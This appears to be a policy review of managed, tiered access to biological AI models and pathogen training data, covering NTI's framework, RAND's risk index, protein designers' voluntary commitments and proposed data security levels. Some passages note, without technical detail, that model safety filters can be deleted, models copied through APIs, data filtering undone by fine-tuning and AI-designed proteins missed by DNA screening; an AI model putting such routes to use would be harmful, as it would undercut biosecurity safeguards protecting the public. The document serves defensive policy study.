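# The Biosecurity Case for Managed Access to Biological AI Models and Data

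## Why biosecurity groups want limits, and what protein designers promised in 2024

Biological AI models learn from biological data, such as protein sequences or genomes, to make predictions or designs in biology. Researchers use them to develop vaccines, drugs and industrial enzymes. Biosecurity specialists, who work to prevent harm from dangerous organisms and toxins, worry that some of these models could also help somebody make a virus or toxin more harmful. Several of their organisations propose managed access, under which developers would give the riskiest models and datasets only to users who pass checks, with stricter checks for higher risks, and would leave most of the field open. The idea took shape in 2023. Many of the scientists who build the models accept part of the reasoning, and in March 2024 a large group of protein designers put in writing what they were willing to commit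 to.

### What a released model is

Proteins are the best-developed area of biological AI. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Some models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predict the shape from the sequence. Others, such as RFdiffusion from the University of Washington, propose new proteins for a purpose the user sets, such as binding to a particular spot on a virus. Both kinds of model output only information. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* that someone still has to make the molecule and find out whether it works.

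These models are much smaller than the ones behind chatbots. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) calculated that RoseTTAFold, a popular open protein-folding model, needed four weeks of training on eight graphics processors, which would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices. GPT-4, OpenAI's best language model at the time, reportedly cost about $63 million. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold for biological models at 10^23 computing operations. RoseTTAFold's training took at most 3.7 × 10^20, less than a two-hundredth of that. A university lab can therefore build such a model, and a government that monitors only large computing clusters will not detect it.

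Academic developers often publish every component of a model, which *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) separates into code, training data and weights. The code contains the architecture and algorithms, and is of little use for biology until someone trains the model. With both the code and the training data, a competent user with enough computing power can build an equivalent model. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and together with the code they make up the finished model. Anyone who has them can run the model, retrain it on new data (fine-tuning) and pass it on without anyone else knowing.

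The alternative to letting users download a model's weights is access through an application programming interface (API). The host keeps the weights on its own server, and users send queries and get answers back. The host can see the queries, refuse some of them and close accounts. Google DeepMind offers both kinds of access to AlphaFold 3. Anyone can query a version of it online, but only users who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

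A host that discovers a problem with its model can change the model or switch it off. A developer who has published the weights can take down the original file, but other people already have copies and can post them again. Carter and Butchello conclude that some version will probably always be available. Much of the case for managed access rests on the fact that publishing weights is irreversible, while a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later.

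### The groups and their first proposals

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. It runs the AIxBio Global Forum, a group of more than 25 experts from AI companies, biosecurity organisations and research institutes. Members include people from India, Jordan and China, according to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*. One reason for setting up the forum, according to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*, was that a handful of mostly Western countries had led AI governance until then. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is a university research centre that studies epidemics and biological threats. RAND is a large American policy research institute with a European branch. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank on extreme risks. Smith, Rose and colleagues at the centre argued in *How the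 UK Government should address the misuse risk* that biological AI models could help someone at several steps of making a weapon.

NTI published the report by Carter, Wheeler and colleagues in October 2023, after interviews with more than 30 specialists. Many interviewees called control over access a fundamental strategy against misuse, but the report's recommendations were more cautious. Carter and colleagues listed access controls for AI models in general among the guardrails ready for wide use, since companies already ran their large chatbots behind APIs. They listed controls specific to biological design tools as a matter for further research, along with controls on data, which many interviewees viewed sceptically. They also warned that restrictions could fall hardest on researchers in low-income countries. Their proposal for an international "AI-Bio Forum" led to the body that NTI now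 runs, which first met in 2024.

Moulange and colleagues presented their paper at a machine-learning workshop later that year. They listed 25 possible measures and picked out seven as especially promising. The seven include "structured access", which in practice means an API with permissions, and "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out. They recognized that small labs could not pay for this and wanted governments to fund shared hosting. They called their proposals theoretical and said someone should test them.

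### How strong the argument is

Biosecurity groups argue that some biological AI models could help a malicious person design a pathogen worse than those in nature, and that safeguards inside a model do not survive the release of its weights. They conclude that somebody has to host the risky models and monitor their use. Because most models carry little risk, they argue, the burden falls on a small part of the field.

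The claim about safeguards has the best evidence. Moulange and colleagues cite Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose safety filter a user could disable by deleting one line of code. In biology, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has studied a sturdier safeguard, in which developers remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that the filtering worked on protein models and was selective, but would not necessarily hold up against later fine-tuning.

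Oversight requires a host almost by definition, because nobody can monitor queries they never see. It is less clear how much a host would catch. Carter and Butchello suggest flagging unusual numbers or patterns of queries, and requests for designs related to high-risk pathogens, but they admit that many of these methods are underdeveloped. A model can also be copied through its API. Moulange and colleagues note that researchers have rebuilt copies of image-classification and language models using only the models' answers.

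The claim about dangerous designs rests partly on evidence and partly on forecasts. For their Global Risk Index, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 57 leading tools, placing 13 in "Red" (high concern) and 15 in "Amber" (needs a closer look). According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, several of the Red tools have capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. This has an obvious harmful use, but the ratings are expert judgements about the tools, not a record of harm. In 2023 Moulange and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attempt to misuse one. The closest they cite to a demonstration is from chemistry, where researchers paired a generative model with a toxicity predictor. The combined system rediscovered known nerve agents and suggested new compounds that the predictor scored as equally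 toxic.

Pathogens are much harder to design than single molecules. Carter and colleagues recall that scientists had the genome of the COVID-19 virus early in the pandemic but could not use it to predict how the virus would spread or how sick it would make people. The field has advanced since 2023, though it apparently has not solved this problem. Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 RAND report that called for tiered access, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Since a leading advocate of the policy says this, it seems fair to treat the AI-designed superbug as a forecast.

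Moulange and colleagues expected misuse to come first from well-resourced and skilled actors, such as state weapons programmes. Access checks hinder such actors least, because anyone with public data and a budget like RoseTTAFold's can train their own model. Managed access does more against people with less money and skill, provided they could operate the tools. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents built on language models can already perform the initial interactions with biological tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. They left it to targeted testing to determine whether those agents can design anything.

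The index supports the claim that most models can stay open less strongly than one might expect. Of its 57 tools, 29 are rated neither Red nor Amber, barely more than half. The raters chose state-of-the-art tools, so the share of worrying ones among all biological AI models is presumably lower, and Carter and Butchello think high-risk tools are probably the smaller group. But under their scheme of four risk levels, only models at the lowest level would be released in full to everyone, so how much of the field stays open depends on where the cutoff for that level is set.

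### What the protein designers promised

The scientists' own initiative began in Seattle on 25 October 2023, a few days before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington invited academics, companies, funders and officials to a summit, including people from the White House science office. According to the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*, the main outcome was a plan for researchers to write their own voluntary guidelines.

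The result was a statement for their own field, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024). Its organisers unveiled it with more than 90 signatures at a protein-engineering conference in Boston on 8 March 2024, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024). By 24 April 2025 it had 186 signatories, including Frances Arnold, who won a Nobel Prize in 2018, and David Baker, the director of the Seattle institute, who won one in 2024 for computational protein design. People outside the field could add their names as supporters, and Tom Inglesby and Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins center and Daniel Gerstein of RAND did so. All of them signed as individuals, and a signature does not imply endorsement by the signatory's institution, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible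 AI development*.

The ten commitments are all voluntary. Signatories will avoid research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse, report concerning practices, and help prepare for and respond to outbreaks. They will buy DNA, which labs order from specialist manufacturers, only from companies that screen orders to the industry standard, and they will help improve that screening. They will also keep evaluating their own design software for safety and security risks and support work on better evaluation methods. Finally, they will hold regular secure meetings, communicate openly about benefits and risks, and revise the commitments.

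Each signatory decides how to carry out the ten promises, and the text doesn't assign anyone to check. The promise about buying DNA is the most concrete, since whether a lab uses a supplier that screens orders is a yes-or-no question.

The signatories treat openness as the default for releasing models. They believe the benefits of sharing scientific methods strongly outweigh the risks, and that nobody should overstate security risks or use them as an unjustified excuse to limit open science. They reserve limits on access for systems with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks". In the commitments themselves, limited release appears only as one possible way to carry out the promise to evaluate software.

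This is a kind of managed access, but it reverses the burden of proof. Carter and Butchello would sort models by what they can do and ask for checks accordingly, before anyone has shown a specific danger. The protein designers would release models by default and hold one back once someone finds a meaningful risk that the developers cannot fix. They do not define "meaningful" or specify who decides. A developer could sign the statement in good faith, find nothing alarming in an evaluation and publish weights that Carter and Butchello would keep behind a registration form.

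### DNA synthesis as the checkpoint

The signatories' main safeguard is a check on the manufacture of synthetic DNA, because, they argue, no computationally designed protein can hurt anyone until somebody makes it. In DNA synthesis screening, the manufacturer compares each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. This works the same way whether the design came from an open or a closed model, and scientists can go on sharing their software. The Institute for Protein Design in Seattle would go further, and its *Responsible AI in Protein Science* calls for screening and logging all synthesised DNA.

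Writing for NTI in 2023, Carter and colleagues recommended that governments legally require screening, which no country did at the time. But they do not think screening is enough on its own, and two weaknesses support their view. First, many manufacturers screen only by choice, which leaves gaps. In the United States, screening still "does not bind the full private market", according to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. Second, screening looks for similarity to known sequences, so it may miss a protein that does what a known toxin does but has a quite different sequence, which an AI model can propose.

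Microsoft, whose chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz signed the statement, took part in a study of this weakness. The team judged that some of its data and tools could help people get past screening, so Microsoft and a partner organisation set up tiered access to them, as Carter and Butchello recount. Protein designers prefer screening and would rather keep access controls for exceptional cases, but this research on screening needed those controls. Screening would make them unnecessary if every manufacturer did it and it could recognise a harmful function in an unfamiliar sequence. Neither is true yet, which is presumably why the signatories promised to help improve screening.

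### Equity, and the missing evidence

One of the statement's principles is equity and international collaboration. The signatories say that they will work toward greater inclusion of the global community, so that more people can take part in the research and share in its benefits. It is a sincere-sounding paragraph with very little in it that anyone could hold them to. None of the ten commitments deals with access for scientists in poorer countries, and the word "equity" comes up there only as one of several aims that good research might serve. If a developer did hold a model back, the statement gives no guidance on who should still get it, what those people would have to show, or who would pay for the hosting. (Where the signatories themselves work is a related matter, for a later section.)

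Rosetta Commons, the network of labs behind the Rosetta protein-modelling software, organised a follow-up workshop in Washington on 10 January 2025 with partners that included CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. About 40 people attended in person (Rosetta Commons, 2025). Four sessions covered the biosecurity landscape, pandemic preparedness, regulation at the point where digital designs become physical, and ways to put the commitments into practice. Rivera, Hanke and colleagues (2025) published the outcome that June in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*. Their recommended actions focus on screening that can cope with AI designs, assessing the risks and benefits of design tools, and regular meetings between scientists and policymakers, and do not include a heading for managed access.

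Around the same time, members of the Rosetta community answered a request for information from the US AI Safety Institute, the government body then working on AI testing. They drew on a roundtable in August 2024, a workshop in Copenhagen that November and a survey. Rosetta Commons summarises their comment, which is not an official position of the network. Their main complaint is that, although everybody agrees policy should follow evidence, there is a "current lack of empirical evidence regarding the actual risks" of purely computational work and no robust way to gather it. They want governments to prioritise synthesis screening and to involve scientists in any rules for models, because even non-binding guidance can change what researchers do.

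The biosecurity groups and the protein designers have ties to each other and are not hostile camps. Samuel Curtis, who worked on the comment as a biosecurity fellow at Rosetta Commons, also co-authored the 2023 paper that recommended structured access. Sentinel Bio funded both his fellowship and NTI's 2026 framework.

The complaint is fair, and it applies to the weakest part of the case for managed access, the claim about dangerous designs. Some of the missing evidence will be hard to get, however. Carter and colleagues pointed out that an evaluator can ask a design tool for hazardous agents, but that making them to see whether they work might be irresponsible. The RAND index uses expert ratings in place of that experiment, which nobody ought to run. A developer with a worrying model therefore has to decide whether to restrict it without the decisive test, and can later lift a needless restriction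 but can't undo the release of a dangerous model. That is a good reason to hold back the few models that look worst. It is a much weaker reason to put checks on models whose danger is speculative, because those checks slow peer review and shut out colleagues from the first day.

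## How tiered access to models would work

NTI's 2024 report *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* called for a written framework for managed access. Carter and Butchello wrote one, which NTI published in January 2026. Before publication, they interviewed people who had experience controlling access, asked 15 others about an early version, and held an online workshop on the full draft. A developer who follows the framework rates the model's risk, decides whether to share the whole model or only let people query it through an API, and then checks users as strictly as the risk and type of access require.

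### Rating the model

Ratings run from 1 (very low) to 4 (high) and depend mainly on how much the model could help someone who wanted to cause harm. Ideally, a developer would assess this with biosecurity experts who know how weapons programmes operate and what holds them back. Many developers lack the contacts and money for that, so Carter and Butchello offer a simpler method. The developer considers in broad terms how someone could misuse that type of tool, then looks for features that should raise the rating. One is new laboratory data, because pathogen data is scarce and a model with measurements nobody else has may be able to do things no public model can. Another is the ability to produce working designs very unlike anything in nature, especially if experiments have confirmed them. A model that works across many kinds of organism should also be rated higher than a narrow one.

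In the paper's examples, level 1 includes a model that scores whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules. Level 2 includes a large general model of protein or genome sequences that nobody has validated in the laboratory. Level 3 includes a model for redesigning a gene-therapy virus. Level 4 includes a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, which its developers validated with new experiments.

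No score or cutoff separates the levels, so two careful labs could rate the same model differently. The level 2 example is rated low partly because nobody has tested its designs, but anyone with the weights and a laboratory could test them. If the results were alarming, the weights would already have spread by the time the developer raised the rating.

### From rating to access

The rating determines who gets what:

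| Risk level | Who may have the full model (code, data and weights) | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the model | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access |

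From level 2 upward, API users would face the checks required to download a model one level lower. Carter and Butchello accept these weaker checks because the host can monitor how the model is used.

The legitimacy checks are cumulative. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user must pass an automatic check of an email address or phone number and show an affiliation with an institution or group that has a proper interest in such tools. Evidence of affiliation could be an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation. If the host does not know the institution, it looks for a website or something similar.

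Users required to have "a reason to access the tool" would also need stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or government ID. They would show that they belong to the scientific community through publications, an ORCID (a researcher's identification number), conferences or an employer with a relevant mission. They would also take a training module on preventing misuse, if one exists. For a level 4 download, the host would assess the project itself by checking grant documents, looking for signs that the institution supports or supervises the work, or contacting a colleague who knows the plans.

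None of the checks for users with "a reason" directly assesses that reason. Carter and Butchello suggest asking for an explanation only when a user's scientific standing is unclear, so a host would learn much more about who the user is than about why they want the model.

The access checks are based on the ones DNA manufacturers run on their customers. When an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, manufacturers often go further than the level 4 checks by asking for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. Their extra strictness seems reasonable, since they ship physical material.

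A licence then governs what people do with a downloaded copy. An ordinary open-source licence is enough at level 1. At level 2, users may pass the model on only to other identifiable, legitimate people, and at levels 3 and 4 they may not pass it on at all. The scheme is weakest here, because it relies on users following the licence, and a single leaked copy makes all the checks useless. Carter and Butchello mention a more secure option, in which approved users work with the weights on protected servers and cannot export them. That probably ought to be the default for level 4.

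### A gene-therapy virus

Gene therapists often use adeno-associated virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells. Patients who are already immune to the virus may fight it off, so a model that designs variants that evade this immunity would be medically useful. Carter and Butchello rate such a model 3. The model was trained only on data from adeno-associated virus, so it is unlikely to work for other viruses, including dangerous ones in which immune evasion would be worrying.

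Suppose a university lab releases the model. A gene-therapy researcher elsewhere wants to download it and retrain it on her own data. She gives her institutional email address, confirms her identity on a video call and points to her publications. She also accepts a licence that forbids her to share the weights. Her colleague, who only wants a few designs, can use the API after the email and affiliation checks. Neither has to document a project.

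A referee who needs the full model to assess the lab's paper should get it too, because Carter and Butchello want hosts to treat peer review as a legitimate reason for access whenever possible. A hobbyist who belongs to no institution or relevant group would probably get no access. If the lab had given the same model a rating of 2, the hobbyist could have used the API without any checks, and the researcher could have downloaded the model by giving only an email address and affiliation.

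### Who does the checking

In the example, the lab has to vet all these people. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes moving much of that work to the user's employer, in a scheme modeled on banks' "know your customer" checks. A university or company would confirm the researcher's identity and purpose and vouch for them. The host would decide which institutions to trust, more strictly for riskier models, and would refuse anyone on government sanctions lists. Researchers without an affiliation would need an institution to sponsor them.

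The host would then screen the model's outputs and watch for behaviour that does not fit the declared purpose. For example, a vaccine developer who generated sequences resembling influenza proteins would pass a review, but a user who had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes would face questions about the same sequences. NTI's version has only a weak test of purpose. Feldman and colleagues focus mainly on the user because nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether a new protein is dangerous. Institutions that keep vouching for problem users would lose access, and hosts would share lists of those they had excluded.

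Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a state could get around their scheme by setting up a front institution, and that an insider with a real job could probe slowly enough to avoid notice. The scheme also fails completely for open-weight models, so they conclude that developers must not make the tools it covers open source. This is much stricter than NTI's proposal, which leaves level 1 models open to everyone and lets approved users download the rest.

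Neither scheme has been tested much. Other fields verify users by institutional affiliation, but *BioTIER* (2026) reports that nobody had done so systematically for AI biosecurity by July 2026, and it lists shared passwords and faked credentials among the obstacles. Building the software is easier than verifying users. *BioFirewall* (2026), a research prototype, implements several of NTI's recommended guardrails, including tiered access, but its user check is a placeholder that someone else would have to connect to a real vetting authority.

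### Which models count as risky

In *Dual-Use Capabilities of Concern of Biological AI Models* (2025), which Carter and Butchello cite, Jassi Pannu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins argued that evaluators should focus on capabilities that could contribute to pandemic-scale disasters, and should test for them before release. A developer would then check whether a model has any of a few specified abilities, instead of placing it on a general scale. Most models presumably have none of them and could stay open. But somebody has to build reliable tests for each ability, and biology has few such tests.

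The Global Risk Index, published in 2025, surveys existing tools. Its team defined eight categories, from protein engineering to experiment automation, and searched for tools in each. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, reports that the team found 1,131 tools, while *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives the number as 1,107. The team rated 57 of them, which came from 24 countries. It scored each one on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores.

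The team recommends action on the 13 tools it rated Red. Of those, 61.5%, or eight tools, were fully open source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That share may be inflated, because availability counts toward the score and an open tool will tend to rank above a closed one with the same abilities. It is more telling that the team found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, which means developers had not been holding back the more worrying tools.

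A developer deciding what to do with a new model cannot look up the answer in the index. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* notes that the index does not disclose which 57 tools the team assessed. The index's scoring rubric is public, though, and Carter and Butchello recommend it as a starting point for assigning their levels. RAND is also building a calculator as part of the index's successor, the Risk Index Observatory. A developer would enter a model's characteristics and release plans and get an estimate of the risk, which RAND stresses will not be a safety certificate.

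Of these approaches, a short list of dangerous capabilities seems the best basis for restricting access, because it gives a developer a definite reason to refuse. Until the tests exist, NTI's levels are easier to use but also easier to dispute.

### What six organisations reported

For their case studies of managed access in practice, Carter and Butchello spoke to people at two small organisations, two US national laboratories, an international vaccine collaboration and a funder that also builds its own models. Several of the organisations were still planning their controls, and one, a foundation that shares datasets, had introduced them mainly so that contributors could publish first.

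The small organisations worried most about money. They had to pay for cloud hosting and lawyers to draft licences, and one expected to spend staff time verifying every user. The national laboratory that builds biodefence tools reported none of these problems because it already had the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures.

Journals were an obstacle even for some well-funded groups. Most scientific journals and many funders want data and tools to be openly available before they will support publication, and several interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what they could hold back. One laboratory runs a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States, and only federal agencies may use it. Its developers found very few journals willing to publish results from a model that readers could not obtain. Academics' careers depend on papers, so difficulty publishing may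 well deter them from restricting access more than hosting fees do.

Nearly everyone lacked guidance on what to restrict. The biodefence laboratory had to assemble its own panel of experts because there is no established method for rating the risk. The epidemic modellers had an easier time only because their government sponsor told them to restrict access. Interviewees asked for standard licences and agreed ways to assess risk.

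The six accounts are useful evidence about whether organisations can run access checks, but they don't show that the checks stop anyone, because none of them describes a suspicious applicant or a user caught for misuse.

### The case against doing it now

Rivera (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from similar facts in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, written for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American research network. Rivera judged managed access "not the most appropriate control" for current models. Security experts have not specified which threats developers should guard against. Until they do, Rivera argued, nobody can say which models need checks, who should carry out those checks, or who should get access.

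An API also hinders research. Scientists often improve a model by retraining it on their own data, which normally requires the weights, and they need the code to combine it with other tools. Rivera's main example is AlphaFold 3. *Nature* published the paper without the code, which even the referees had not seen, and a group of researchers protested in an open letter. At that point outsiders could submit only ten jobs a day, with a fixed set of small molecules. The protesters warned that other groups would waste effort rebuilding the model, as researchers had already done by recreating AlphaFold 2 as the open-source OpenFold. Rebuilding also weakens security, because restricting one model achieves little once an open equivalent exists.

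Finally, academic groups cannot afford to run managed access, because research grants rarely cover servers or the work of building an API and maintaining it for years. Protein designers also aren't trained to judge which applicants are trustworthy.

NTI's framework came out four months later and answers much of this, though not as a formal rebuttal. Rivera had interviewed Carter and later contributed to the NTI project. Carter and Butchello point out that some APIs let users retrain a model without seeing the weights, and that approved users can still have the whole model. On cost, they want funders to pay for shared platforms, with free or cheap hosting for developers who follow the access procedures. A platform would handle licences, monitoring and user checks for many models at once. It could also attract users by letting them compare similar tools and run them without much technical skill.

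The paper's interviewees also saw problems with platforms, which would be expensive to build and maintain. Foreign scientists might avoid one run by the US government, and some researchers fear that revealing what they work on could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

Rivera wants something similar, writing that riskier models are likely in the near to medium term and that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories should prepare to host them under tiered access. That plan would raise the worry about government platforms, but Rivera's support for tiered access narrows the dispute to whether developers should restrict anything yet. The lack of threat models is a strong argument against putting checks on today's ordinary tools, and Carter and Butchello, who concede that nobody has established best practices for assigning risk levels, do not really have an answer to it. But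 the platforms will take time to build and both sides want them, so the lack of threat models is a poor reason to wait.

### Who has adopted it

RAND's August 2026 report treats access control as one part of a larger defence. According to Axios, its nine measures serve four aims: managing access to dangerous information, keeping people from getting weapon materials, detecting misuse early, and deterring attacks. Tiered access serves the first aim. Guerra, the lead author, was more worried about open tools from universities and research institutes than about drug companies' tools, which are mostly proprietary and so already restricted.

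Adoption so far follows the same split. OpenAI has gone furthest with GPT-Rosalind, a language model specialised for biology and drug discovery. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for vetted business customers in the United States, and eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply since 11 September. An applicant must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and limit use to approved people in a secure environment. The institution is responsible for its scientists, as in Feldman and colleagues' proposal. OpenAI also funds access for trusted developers of biological defences, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

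Anthropic restricts particular uses of its general models. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that in August 2026 Claude Fable 5 passed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and that Anthropic planned to give vetted researchers fuller access. Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)* now lists such access for vetted research organisations. The Claude Science app is a public beta and requires no special vetting.

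These are language models, but NTI wrote its framework for models trained on biological data. Google DeepMind limits its protein-design model AlphaProteo to selected researchers. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and gives academics a smaller version to download. CEPI, which funds epidemic vaccines, has committed to an access platform for its tools but is still developing it. Two drug-design companies, Nabla and Isomorphic Labs, let no outsiders use their latest models, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), but that is ordinary commercial secrecy.

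Much of the field remains open. Boltz-2, a widely used model for predicting protein structures, is open source, and so is RFdiffusion3, the newest version of the protein-design model from Seattle. A survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Yassif, Teran and Palmer likewise write in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails* that most users can reach powerful models without encountering a guardrail. Hugging Face, a site where many developers post their models, already lets them require users to register and accept a licence before downloading the files. This basic check covers part of what NTI asks for at level 2, although a small lab with high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even that.

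## How access to pathogen data would be controlled

Some biosecurity specialists would rather control the data used to train future biological models, because a lab that cannot get a model can often rebuild it. These models are small, so the computing power is cheap, and code is easy to find. About 58% of biological models come with open code for running them, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Laboratory measurements cost far more. AlphaFold was trained on roughly 200,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over several decades.

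Functional data, which record what a biological sequence does, are especially scarce. Sequencing a virus's genome is quick and cheap, but learning how a change in the genome alters the virus's behaviour requires experiments in a suitable laboratory. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu and colleagues described the shortage of functional data as a current barrier to more capable models. They noted that automated laboratories can do a growing share of the work, so the barrier may not last.

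Some developers already voluntarily leave virus data out of training. Pannu said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that they are making their best guess about which data are risky because they have no expert-backed guidance. She wants legitimate researchers to have the data, but not through anonymous downloads.

### Who is behind the proposal

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. It was written for a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference by a group led by Pannu, Allison Berke of RAND and Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made the policy case in the journal *Science* in February 2026. An earlier RAND paper by Berke and five co-authors, *Data and AI-Enabled Biological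 Design*, published in June 2025, covers the risks of biological training data and the opportunities to govern them. The workshop paper cites it as a rare exception in a literature that mostly concerns models.

A wider group of scientists supports the general idea. In February 2025, researchers met in California to mark 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists had discussed the safety of genetic engineering. Attendees could publish appeals, called entreaties, if at least 10% of attendees endorsed them, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. More than 100 researchers endorsed one that called for preventing the use of AI to develop bioweapons and for a system to control access to data. Bloomfield and colleagues, four of whom had joined the appeal, expanded on it with their own framework.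 Axios later reported that the researchers had endorsed Bloomfield and Pannu's framework, but their endorsement was of the earlier appeal.

### The five levels

Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much each type could add to the dangerous abilities of a model trained on it. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond. The vast majority of biological data would fall into BDL-0 and stay open. Each level from BDL-1 upward keeps the security measures of the level below and adds more.

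| Level | Data | Check on users | Security measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genomes, protein sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | "Managed access" | Access logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, limits on download volume |
| BDL-2 | Functional data on virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Hardware security keys, watermarks |
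| BDL-3 | Functional data on virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use | Trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | Functional data on virus families that could cause human pandemics, especially on variants more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance | Trusted research environment with further identity checks and record-keeping |

Suppose a group at a university sequences the genome of a crop plant. The genome is BDL-0 data, so the group can post it in a public archive as it would today. Another group sequences viruses from farm animals, and those genomes are BDL-1 data. Other scientists could still download them, but the archive would log who downloaded what and might detect a sudden bulk download or a login from an unexpected country.

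The last group measures how changes in a human virus affect its behaviour. These functional data are BDL-3 or BDL-4, depending on whether the virus belongs to a family that could cause a pandemic. A vaccine researcher elsewhere who wanted to use them would need approval, and would then work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where users can analyse data but not download them. She would submit code to run on the data, and a reviewer would check the results before release, allowing out summary statistics but not dangerous sequences.

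If a model were trained on the most hazardous data, its weights would have to stay where the data is held. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes data levels and NTI's access scheme for models as complementary. Both would apply here, because whoever hosts the model would also need a way to decide who may query it.

Health researchers already work like this. Bloomfield and colleagues point to OpenSAFELY, which holds English health records, and to an American collection of COVID-19 records, but they acknowledge that neither has had to support large AI training runs. The National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, describe a US health research programme called All of Us in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Users must pass an exam and describe each study publicly, and their institutions must sign contracts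 taking responsibility for them. Users can build a model on the programme's secure workbench, but they can't take it out or use the data to train a model elsewhere. For this reason the National Academies doubted that All of Us was a good template for governing AI training data.

Several of the other security measures are closer to research ideas than to products. Watermarks, hidden identifiers for tracing a leak, are hard to preserve once somebody edits the data. Recognising users by how they type requires months of recordings. Confidential computing would hide the data even from system administrators, but keeping sensitive data hidden throughout a research project "may be very difficult or impossible". Bloomfield and colleagues describe these problems, but they give only short labels for the checks on people, so it is unclear how advance screening at BDL-4 would differ from approving the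 intended use at BDL-3.

### Does withholding data withhold ability?

The levels make sense only if a model that lacks a type of data also lacks the matching ability. Results from two well-known models, ESM3 and Evo 2, suggest that it does. ESM3's developers left viral proteins out of the training data for its open version, which then did noticeably worse on virus tasks. Evo 2, which learns from genomes, was trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes, and it was poor at predicting the fitness of human viruses (roughly, how well different variants function and reproduce). Evo 2 is the weaker evidence because nobody knows how well it would have done with the missing genomes (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*).

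Their study, which AISI summarized in October 2026, makes that kind of comparison for an older protein model, ESM-2. They trained it at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins, and compared each version's predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, going from the smallest size to the largest raised the average rank correlation (where 1 is a perfect match) by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but only 0.071 for a filtered one. Filtering therefore removed roughly two-thirds of the benefit of scale on viral proteins, though with a wide margin of error. On other proteins, the two models gained almost exactly the same amount.

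The loss was very uneven across viral families, however. In the largest filtered model, the retrovirus family accounted for about 77.5% of the lost performance at predicting viral sequences. It was also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that predictions about mutations had got worse. Later training can restore the missing ability, which is a reason to control access to the data rather than rely on each developer to filter them.

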